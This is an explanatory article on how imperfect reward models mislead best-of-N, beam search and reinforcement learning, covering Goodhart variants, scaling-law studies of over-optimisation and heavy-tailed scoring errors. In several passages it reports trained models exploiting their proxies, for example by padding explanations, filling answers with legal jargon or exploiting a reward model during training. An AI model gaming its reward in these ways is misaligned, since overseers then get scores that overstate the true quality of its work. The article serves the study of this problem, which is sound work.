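# How imperfect reward models mislead guided search

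## Searching with a stand-in for the real goal

Guided search improves the output of an AI system without retraining it. The system produces several candidates, such as chatbot answers, computer programs or wing shapes. A scorer gives each one a number, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The qualities people want are usually slow or expensive to measure, so developers score something easier to measure instead. A search that optimizes hard for this substitute tends to find candidates whose scores overstate how well they meet the real goal.

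Suppose a user asks a chatbot why a loaf of bread failed to rise. The *base model*, the language model that proposes candidates before any scoring, writes 100 answers. Each answer has a *true reward*, which is how much it would help the user. Nobody will pay an expert to read all 100, so the developers use a *proxy*, meaning any score used in place of the true reward. Here the proxy is a *reward model*, a second network that learned from past human judgements to predict which finished answers people prefer. OpenAI, which trains reward models for this purpose, gives "How helpful is this response?" as a typical true objective, which people can assess only by checking carefully.

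### Best-of-N, beam search and KL divergence

*Best-of-N* draws N finished answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) formally defines a language model as a map from a prompt to a probability distribution over responses, and a reward model as a map from a prompt and a response to a real number, with higher numbers for better responses. Real reward models meet that last condition only roughly. Best-of-N is simple, but it can compete with more complex methods. OpenAI found that its question-answering system WebGPT did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself towards higher scores.

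*Beam search* scores answers while they are still unfinished, whereas best-of-N scores them only once they are complete. For example, the base model might write 16 opening sentences about the bread. The system keeps the four with the highest scores, has the model continue each in four ways, scores the 16 longer fragments, and repeats this until the answers are complete. This concentrates computing time on promising openings, but the system never returns to an opening it has dropped.

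Either method changes which answers the user is likely to see, and *KL divergence* measures the size of that change. It is the average, over the answers the search returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the search made each one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A search that accepted the first answer to fall in the top 1% of scores would make every such answer 100 times likelier, for a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 also favors high-scoring answers, but without a fixed cutoff. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 3.6 nats for N = 100.

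Best-of-N moves the distribution slowly because its KL divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N. OpenAI estimates that reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn against using KL divergence to compare different search methods. In their experiments, reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, and some changes to a model increase KL divergence without affecting any reward.

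### Three ways for a score to be wrong

*Noise* is random error unrelated to the candidate's content. For example, one reader gives the bread answer a 6 and another gives it an 8.

*Truncation bias* is the systematic error that comes from scoring part of an answer, or a shortened evaluation, as if it were the whole. For example, an answer that begins by asking how warm the kitchen was may score low after one sentence but be the most useful of a hundred candidates by the fifth.

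*Misspecification* means that the proxy measures something other than the true reward. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length even after extra words stop helping. They had seen this in models that wrote very long replies where people would have preferred short ones.

Averaging several independent scores of the same answer reduces noise but not truncation bias or misspecification, because every score contains the same mistake.

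### The optimizer's curse

Noise in estimates causes problems even when the estimates are unbiased, meaning that errors upwards and downwards cancel on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered a decision maker who makes an unbiased estimate of the value of each of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option is worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its value was overestimated.

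If three options are all worth zero and the errors in their estimated values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. A decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimate therefore expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. With 30 options, the average gap grows to about two standard deviations.

Real differences between the options weaken the curse, though less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced their published figures after a reader's query exposed an error in the simulation:

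| Gap between the options' true values | Average disappointment, as printed in 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of 1, someone who picks correctly almost three times in four still overestimates the winner by half a standard deviation.

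Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker states in advance how the true values are likely to be spread, combines that with each estimate, and ranks the options by the result. This lowers high estimates, and lowers noisier ones more. If all the estimates are equally noisy and the decision maker has the same prior expectations for every option, the correction changes the predicted values but not the ranking.

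When some estimates are noisier than others, correcting for the noise can change which option is chosen. A commenter on the post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each with an estimate on its lid. One lid reads 50 and has no error. The other nine have large random errors, and the highest reads 60, but all nine boxes hold 45 coins. A chooser who discounts the noisy estimates takes the box marked 50. Other commenters were less satisfied with the correction because it requires a prior and an estimate of the noise, and a bad guess at either can hide the original mistake.

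### Four Goodhart effects

Discussions of proxies usually invoke Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant argued in a December 2017 post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, that the law combines at least four mechanisms. Most of its examples come from basketball, with playing ability as the goal and height as the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) then gave each mechanism a small formal model in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*.

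The *regressional* effect causes the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the best player may be 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer would probably not play as well.

An *extremal* effect appears when selection reaches candidates unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. For example, Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes: a simple formula may fit ordinary cases but omit terms that matter only at the extremes, or the relationship itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limits. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation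 and extrapolation. It describes extremal effects as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

*Causal* effects require someone to intervene. For example, a person might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball to grow, but playing basketball does not make people taller. *Adversarial* effects require a second party with its own aims, such as aspiring professional players who know that scouts look for height and lie about theirs.

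A search that only picks among finished answers should have no causal effects, since Garrabrant notes that they disappear when one samples cases with a high proxy value without changing the proxy itself. Gao and colleagues use the label "causal" more loosely. In their example, informative answers are both longer and better, so selecting for length yields longer answers without improving quality. They expect this to look much like the regressional effect, and under Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions it would be a regressional or extremal effect. On adversarial effects, Gao and colleagues judged their 2022 models too weak to manipulate a scorer on purpose but thought it plausible that later systems would. The taxonomy, whose models define the proxy on complete states of a system, has no category for truncation bias.

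### The normal case

Garrabrant calls the regressional effect the most benign of the four. If it is the only one present, a searcher should still choose the candidate with the highest proxy score. A short calculation shows how much true value to expect from that choice.

Let the true reward average zero across the base model's answers, with standard deviation σ. Assume that the true reward and the proxy are jointly normal with correlation ρ: both follow bell curves, and the expected value of one changes in a straight line with the other. Write m_N for the expected maximum of N independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's proxy score then lies, on average, m_N of the proxy's standard deviations above its mean. An answer whose proxy score lies z standard deviations above the mean has an expected true reward of ρσz. Putting m_N in place of z gives

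expected true reward of the winner = ρ × σ × m_N

The quantity m_N grows slowly with N. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the standard upper bound, the square root of 2 log N, but it is loose at ordinary values of N. At N = 100, the bound is 3.03, while m_N is about 2.51.

Now suppose the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, each with a variance of 1. The proxy then has a variance of 2, a standard deviation of 1.41, and a correlation of 0.71 with the true reward. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a proxy score of 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.55, and a true reward of 0.71 × 2.51, or about 1.77. The other half of its score is noise. A scorer without noise would have found an answer with a true reward of 2.51, while an answer picked at random averages zero.

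| N | m_N | KL divergence (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.62 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 5.91 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Gao and colleagues derive the same split in general form, in which the search raises true reward and noise in proportion to their variances.

These are averages, and individual winners vary. *The random analyst* (2026), which applies the same algebra to scientific results found by searching, shows that a share 1 − ρ² of the original variance remains however large the search. In the bread example, the true reward of the best-of-100 answer has a standard deviation of about 0.77, so roughly one winner in a hundred is worse than the average answer.

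In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) tested the normal formula on real searches. Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test items. Hu and Tang chose the best rewrite in each batch using some of the items, then scored it again on the rest. They used the formula to predict what share of the winner's apparent advantage would remain in the second measurement. Across nine settings, the predictions were off by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this share when a few rewrites were disastrously bad. When only 16 items were used to choose the winner, between 1% and 51% of the advantage remained.

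### What it takes to do worse than a random pick

With normal distributions and a positive ρ, more search keeps raising the winner's worth, even as the gap between its score and its worth widens. At ρ = 0 the search amounts to a random pick, and only a negative ρ makes it worse than that. So when Gao and colleagues saw true reward rise and then fall as the search intensified, they could infer that independent normal noise was not the whole explanation.

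A positive correlation guarantees much less when the normal assumptions fail. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves that best-of-N performance never declines when errors are independent and normally distributed, but that it can fall below random selection when normally distributed errors are largest on the worst answers. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reaches a similar result for answers that are either right or wrong.

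Suppose that scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong answers. If we compare one correct answer with one wrong answer, the correct one scores higher about two times in three. But a score of 5 is 4 standard deviations above the mean for correct answers and only 2.5 above it for wrong ones, so a score above 5 is about 200 times more likely to come from a wrong answer. With a thousand candidates, half of them wrong, the highest-scoring one is almost always wrong.

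Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this because they average over all the answers, while best-of-N depends on the few with the highest scores. Gui and colleagues point out that at N = 64, about half of the answers it selects come from the top 1% of scores. The problem seems uncommon in practice. The same researchers examined 65 pairings of a task with a learned reward model, and in six of them, all involving writing code, the answers in the top eighth of scores were worse than average.

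Very large errors can also mislead the search if they are frequent enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the error distribution determines which form applies.

Shifted data can also cause harm, and this is usually how misspecification does so. A learned scorer is most reliable on candidates like those in its training data, but a search looks for exceptional ones. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) observe in *WingBench* that learned predictions can become unreliable on the unusual designs that optimisation favours. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which a model that is accurate on its historical data from randomly assigned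 treatments recommends a treatment with no real benefit.

Early pruning adds a risk that best-of-N does not have. Repeated sampling without guidance keeps every finished answer, so a later check can still find the one good answer in a hundred. Beam search can discard the opening of that answer because of one mistakenly low score, then use its remaining compute on variations of something worse.

Finally, the right comparison may be the current version rather than a random pick. In Hu and Tang's experiments, each rewrite would replace an instruction that already worked, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements. In their model, if every candidate is slightly worse than the current version, the system still accepts one whenever noise raises its score enough, so real performance falls while the log records a gain each time. Trying more candidates per round makes these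 false gains more frequent. This decline appeared in their exploratory runs but not in the pre-registered ones, where the main problem was inflated scores. Final scores exceeded accuracy on fresh items by 13 to 20 percentage points when the system chose on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it chose on 256.

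## Best-of-N and reinforcement learning against a simulated human judge

*Over-optimisation* is the stage of a search at which the proxy score still rises while the true reward falls. To find where it begins, researchers need the true reward of many answers at many levels of search. The true reward differs only slightly from one level to the next, so each level takes a large number of judgements, and human judges are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judge with a large reward model, which they called the *gold model*, and treated its score as the true reward.

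### The gold-model experiment

OpenAI had trained the gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, on human preferences while developing InstructGPT, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3. The base model, a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on human-written demonstrations, generated pairs of answers to the same prompt. The gold model scored both answers, and the researchers marked the higher-scoring one as preferred. They collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held back 10% for testing, and used the rest to train proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

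They then searched for answers with high proxy scores using either best-of-N or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps. The gold model scored the results of both methods, but its scores did not influence either search. The researchers set the base model's average gold score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1.

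One of the prompts was a riddle: what is full of holes but still holds water? A proxy with 12 million parameters picked these winners:

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

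Best-of-N selected the right answer at N = 10, but by N = 100 it selected a sentence about a tornado, which had a far higher proxy score and a lower gold score. Gold scores for a single prompt often fluctuate like this. Their rise and fall becomes smooth only when averaged over many prompts.

### The best-of-N curve

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. For best-of-N, they calculated the KL divergence from N alone, using the formula given earlier.

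To derive the formula, let u be the share of the base model's answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Best-of-N makes an answer at rank u about N × u^(N−1) times likelier than before. KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning answers, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the winner of N draws, log u averages −1/N. The result is

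KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

This assumes that the base model almost never writes the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that in general the formula is only an upper bound. Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability and the reward model prefers "yes". However many answers the system draws, it can at most double the probability of "yes", so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with N. The formula is accurate for long answers, where any exact wording is very improbable, but can be far off for short factual ones.

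For best-of-N, the average gold score R followed a simple curve:

R = d(α − βd)

Here α is the gain per unit of distance at the start of the search, and β determines how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). The score returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

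For example, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to N of about 147.

| N | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is nearly flat around its peak. Sampling 16 answers gives 90% of the maximum gain with about a ninth of the computation needed to reach the peak, and sampling 1,000, which is past the peak, loses only 5% of that gain. It would take about 24 million answers per prompt to do worse than the base model. With a poor proxy, α is smaller and β is larger, so the peak is lower and is reached with fewer answers.

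The researchers chose the formula after seeing searches of up to 1,000 answers, or about 6 nats. It then predicted the gold scores well in a new search of up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they already had. The proxy scores rose roughly in proportion to d, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict them.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in α mainly to regressional effects. They attribute the β term mainly to extremal effects, which arise as the search reaches answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

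### Reinforcement learning and the limits of KL divergence

For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

R = d(α − β log d)

The slope is now α − β − β log d, so the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds for very small changes to the model. They kept it because the alternatives with a finite slope either predicted worse or needed an extra parameter.

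Direct alignment methods train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score for such methods and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted them well. A quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues used for best-of-N, had a similar error, so the data support a rise and fall in the gold score more firmly than they support either formula.

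KL divergence is a misleading scale for comparing how soon best-of-N and reinforcement learning over-optimise, because the two methods accumulate it in different ways. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to improve the gold score, as mentioned earlier, and to damage it. But best-of-N always selects from the base model's own answers, while each PPO step starts from the model that the previous step produced. PPO's changes therefore build up, and its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A tiny change in the right place can also alter a model's behaviour a great deal.

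The proxy score gives a fairer comparison, since best-of-N and reinforcement learning both optimize it. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the scores but eventually reached a higher gold score than best-of-N.

Developers often try to prevent over-optimisation with a *KL penalty*, which subtracts more from the reward as the model moves further from the base model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. Training settled at a smaller KL divergence, but the gold score at any given divergence was the same as without the penalty. The proxy score at that divergence was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

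Later work has not settled the matter. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) views the penalty more favourably, stating that a stronger one reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence but may require more training steps. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, got their best results with a very weak penalty. They trained models to write stories and used a 32-billion-parameter gold model to rate them in Elo points, a scale based on pairwise wins. The peak rating rose from 357 to 1,122 points as they cut the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 0.002. They did not test lower values, so the best setting may be lower still.

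### Better proxies and larger base models

Larger proxies allowed more search before the gold score fell. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-N experiments, α and β changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same value of α fit every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. The researchers could use these trends to predict the highest gold score that a proxy of a given size would reach.

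The amount of training data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one lowered the test loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Random guessing gives 0.693. Above the threshold, more data improved every proxy, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger proxies did not need much less data to cross the threshold. This result contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to their experiment.

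They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one and tested it with newer models. In their theory, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the developers have M comparisons. If a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, then

expected gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)})

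The first limit comes from the amount of search. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and the developers have learned nothing about the rest. Once the KL divergence passes log(1 + 2pM), more search cannot raise this ceiling.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and drew up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The peak gold score grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this relationship explained 99% of the variation, while a linear relationship with M explained 57%. Log M did almost as well for that proxy, so the exact shape is uncertain, but both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns. If the square-root formula continued to hold, repeating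 the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. The formula also fitted well when random errors reversed a third of the labels.

Which answers a proxy misjudges matters as well as how many. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared proxies that misjudged different parts of the quality range. When a proxy was wrong about the best answers, results looked acceptable at low KL divergence and collapsed as it grew. A proxy that ranked only the top 10% correctly and misjudged the rest came close to the ideal curve at moderate KL divergence.

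Raychev and colleagues also found that a proxy's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will withstand optimisation. Their proxies were language models that compared two stories and named the better one. Those that wrote out their reasoning first agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the proxies that answered directly trained better writers, as rated by the gold model. The written reasoning may not be the cause, because the two kinds of proxy were also trained differently. In a separate test, a reasoning proxy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%.

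Gao and colleagues compared base models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found little sign that the larger one exploited the proxy's mistakes more. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the search, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. With only two sizes, they could not rule out a trend.

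Raychev and colleagues found that larger writers peaked earlier when the proxy reasoned before answering. Their 8-billion-parameter writer peaked after about 130 training steps, the 4-billion one after about 320, and the two smaller ones near the end of the run at about 460. With a proxy that answered directly, larger writers did better. The early peaks do not directly contradict the 2022 result, because Raychev and colleagues counted training steps and Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence. A larger model may reach the same KL divergence in fewer steps.

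### What a simulated judge leaves out

A gold model can also be wrong. In the riddle, it gave the pothole 0.55 and the sponge only 0.48. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. A labeller might, for example, choose an answer that only looks right. The real loss from over-optimisation could therefore begin earlier than the gold score indicates.

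A clear warning of this kind appeared in one setting of the story-writing experiment, where 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the writer began with the same line. Nothing like that appeared in the gold model's training data, which consisted of Reddit votes on human-written stories. A second AI judge compared outputs from writers trained with the two kinds of proxy and preferred those from the direct-answer proxies in only 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split.

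Human judges are also less consistent than simulated ones, as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes about its own experiments. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) showed in *AlpacaFarm* that this can change the result. They paid crowdworkers to compare answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, trained a reward model on those choices, and asked people to judge the optimised answers. The share of answers that people preferred to those of a fixed competitor rose and then fell with further optimisation, as in the gold-model experiments. When GPT-4 replaced the people in both roles, the share no longer fell, even though GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human judges about as often as another person did (65% against 66%).

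Dubois and colleagues then made the simulation less consistent by combining 13 simulated judges and reversing 25% of the training labels at random. The fall returned. They suspect that inconsistent labels lead to a worse reward model, which then misleads the search. Inconsistency cannot be the only cause, because Gao and colleagues' gold model always gave the same pair the same label and their curves still fell.

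Human preferences also change as the answers improve, while a gold model's scoring stays fixed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this shift during the training of Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. Every two weeks, the company collected human judgements of the newest answers to 200–300 prompts. With early versions of the model, annotators cared most about whether an answer covered everything in the request. With later, stronger versions, they gave more weight to whether it stayed on topic. A reward model trained once on the early judgements would have kept rewarding coverage.

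Reflection AI used the new judgements to recalibrate both its reward model and a separate automatic judge that tracked progress. That judge's ratings of Beam rose early under the first training recipe, then collapsed as Beam exploited its reward model, and they levelled off under the second. They rose throughout training under the final recipe, which had stronger judges and penalties for the exploits the company had found. The automatic judge predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with a rival model, GLM 5.2, and Beam won 56.3% when humans rated them. Over-optimisation therefore still occurs with a recent large model, but regular human checks can keep an automatic judge close to people's preferences.

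Gao and colleagues had predicted a benefit from such updates. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total exceeds that of a single long run by βd log k. The formula cannot hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit. In simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

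### Tests with a known true reward

Tasks whose answers a computer can check don't need a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) used a proxy reward to train a model on legal questions with known answers. Between training steps 15 and 45, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and improved on only four.

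The KL divergence logged at step 45 was 0.007 nats, far below the peaks in the 2022 experiments. Training software often logs KL divergence per token (a word or piece of a word). If it did so here, the figure for a whole answer would be much larger. Even so, the early fall in accuracy shows that a small KL divergence does not guarantee safety when the proxy rewards the wrong thing from the start.

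*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of different reward errors by adding controlled errors to an exact reward. The task used rules that allow or block an action, such as a software agent's request to use a tool. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain each decision by naming the features of the request that caused it. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so the researchers could compute the correct explanations exactly and score every answer during training.

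One proxy checked only whether the features named in an explanation were enough to determine the decision. Naming extra features never lowers that score, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Training on this misspecified proxy lowered the true reward from 0.731 to 0.667, while the proxy score ended at 0.940. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871.

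When the researchers added random errors to the record of which features an explanation had named, the model learned less but did not start padding. A third proxy rewarded the correct decision and ignored the explanation. Almost every answer soon earned the full reward, so the algorithm had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Using a language model as the judge did no harm, because it mostly ranked the explanations in the right order.

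The padding result had the same direction in all ten repeat runs, which covered two model families and several training set-ups. The sufficiency proxy produced a lower true reward than the exact reward did, and in seven runs the difference exceeded two standard errors. The size of the difference varied between set-ups, and five preregistered attempts to explain the variation did not yield a formula for it.

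## Rare but very large scoring errors

A reward model can judge almost every answer sensibly and still give an absurdly high score to one answer in a million, which a search for high scores may then find. A KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that the penalty can fail completely. Whether it does depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

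### Light and heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, for every t > 0,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows

A distribution that is not heavy-tailed is *light-tailed*. Normally distributed errors are light-tailed. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about one error in 740 exceeds 3, but fewer than one in 10^197 exceed 30. Power laws are heavy-tailed. If the probability of an error exceeding x falls as 1/x³, exceeding a threshold ten times larger is only 1,000 times rarer, whatever the original threshold.

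### The one-in-a-million example

Suppose ordinary answers score around 0, but the base model writes one faulty answer with probability one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000. Now adjust the model so that it writes this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. The expected proxy reward rises by about 100. The KL divergence is

0.01 × log(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × log(0.99 / 0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

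That is less than half the KL divergence of best-of-2, which is 0.19 nats. Unless the faulty answer is extremely harmful, the true reward hardly changes, because 99% of the answers come from the same distribution as before.

If even larger errors exist, a smaller shift in probability may produce the same gain. A score of 1 million adds 100 to the average if its probability is only one in 10,000. The table compares three kinds of tail. In each, a score of 10,000 or more has a base probability of one in a million. Each row shows a change that adds about 100 to the expected proxy reward.

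| Mistaken score | New probability | KL with a power-law tail | KL with an exponential tail | KL with a normal tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0011 | 0.14 | 11 |
| 100 million | 1 in a million | 0.000013 | 0.14 | 1,130 |

The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly the answer's new probability times the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become. The new probability is inversely proportional to the score, so the divergence approaches zero at high scores only if the logarithm grows more slowly than the score, which is the definition of a heavy tail.

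### What the theorems assume

This construction proves the first theorem of Kwa and colleagues. If scores are heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target average score and any KL limit, however small, some other model reaches the target within the limit. Their second theorem shows that if scores are light-tailed, a small KL divergence can raise the average only slightly. Together, the theorems imply that when the errors are heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some models have an enormous proxy reward but almost exactly the base model's true reward. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. It does not require the error and the true reward to be independent.

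The reassuring result assumes that error and true reward are independent and light-tailed, and that true reward has no upper limit. As developers weaken the KL penalty, the average true reward of the model that scores best after the penalty grows without limit. For example, suppose error and true reward are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the penalty subtracts k points per nat. That model has an average true reward of 1/k and a KL divergence of 1/k², so halving k doubles the true reward and quadruples the divergence.

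The theorem also requires that a best model exist at every penalty strength. With an exponential tail, the penalised score has no maximum once the penalty is weak enough, so there is no best model. The guarantee is therefore safest for tails that shrink faster than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

Catastrophic Goodhart shows that certain models exist, but training may not find them. A run that samples 100,000 answers has only about a 10% chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence are more likely to grow together during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level. Once a few huge errors supply most of the reward, a model can gain more reward by making those errors larger than by keeping its ordinary answers good.

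### Heavy-tailed errors in best-of-N

Best-of-N needs a much larger KL divergence to exploit a single answer, because it can make an answer at most N times as likely. To return the one-in-a-million answer 1% of the time, it must draw about 10,000 candidates, which gives a KL divergence of 8.2 nats, a hundred times that of the model adjusted directly. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. If the probability of a score above x falls roughly as e^(−x^θ), the average score of the best-of-N answer grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). This covers heavy tails of that form, where θ is below 1, but not power laws.

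However, limiting the proxy reward does not guarantee any true reward. Suppose the true reward is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer scores 20. If the error has the same distribution, the most likely explanation is an even split, with 10 from the true reward and 10 from the error, because two fairly large values are far more probable than one very large one, as in the earlier normal case. Now suppose the error follows a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall as 1/x³. An error of 20 on an average answer is then about 10^20 times more likely than an even split.

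| Proxy score | Average true reward, normal error | Average true reward, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the highest score among 1,000 answers is typically around 10, and among a million it is around 100. More search therefore brings the true reward of the selected answer back towards zero, the value of a random pick.

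Kwa and colleagues prove both patterns for a search that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold, which closely resembles best-of-N. Both proofs assume that the error is independent of the true reward. The proof of the return to the average also assumes that the true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail than the error. If the true reward is heavy-tailed too, an extreme score may come from a very good answer.

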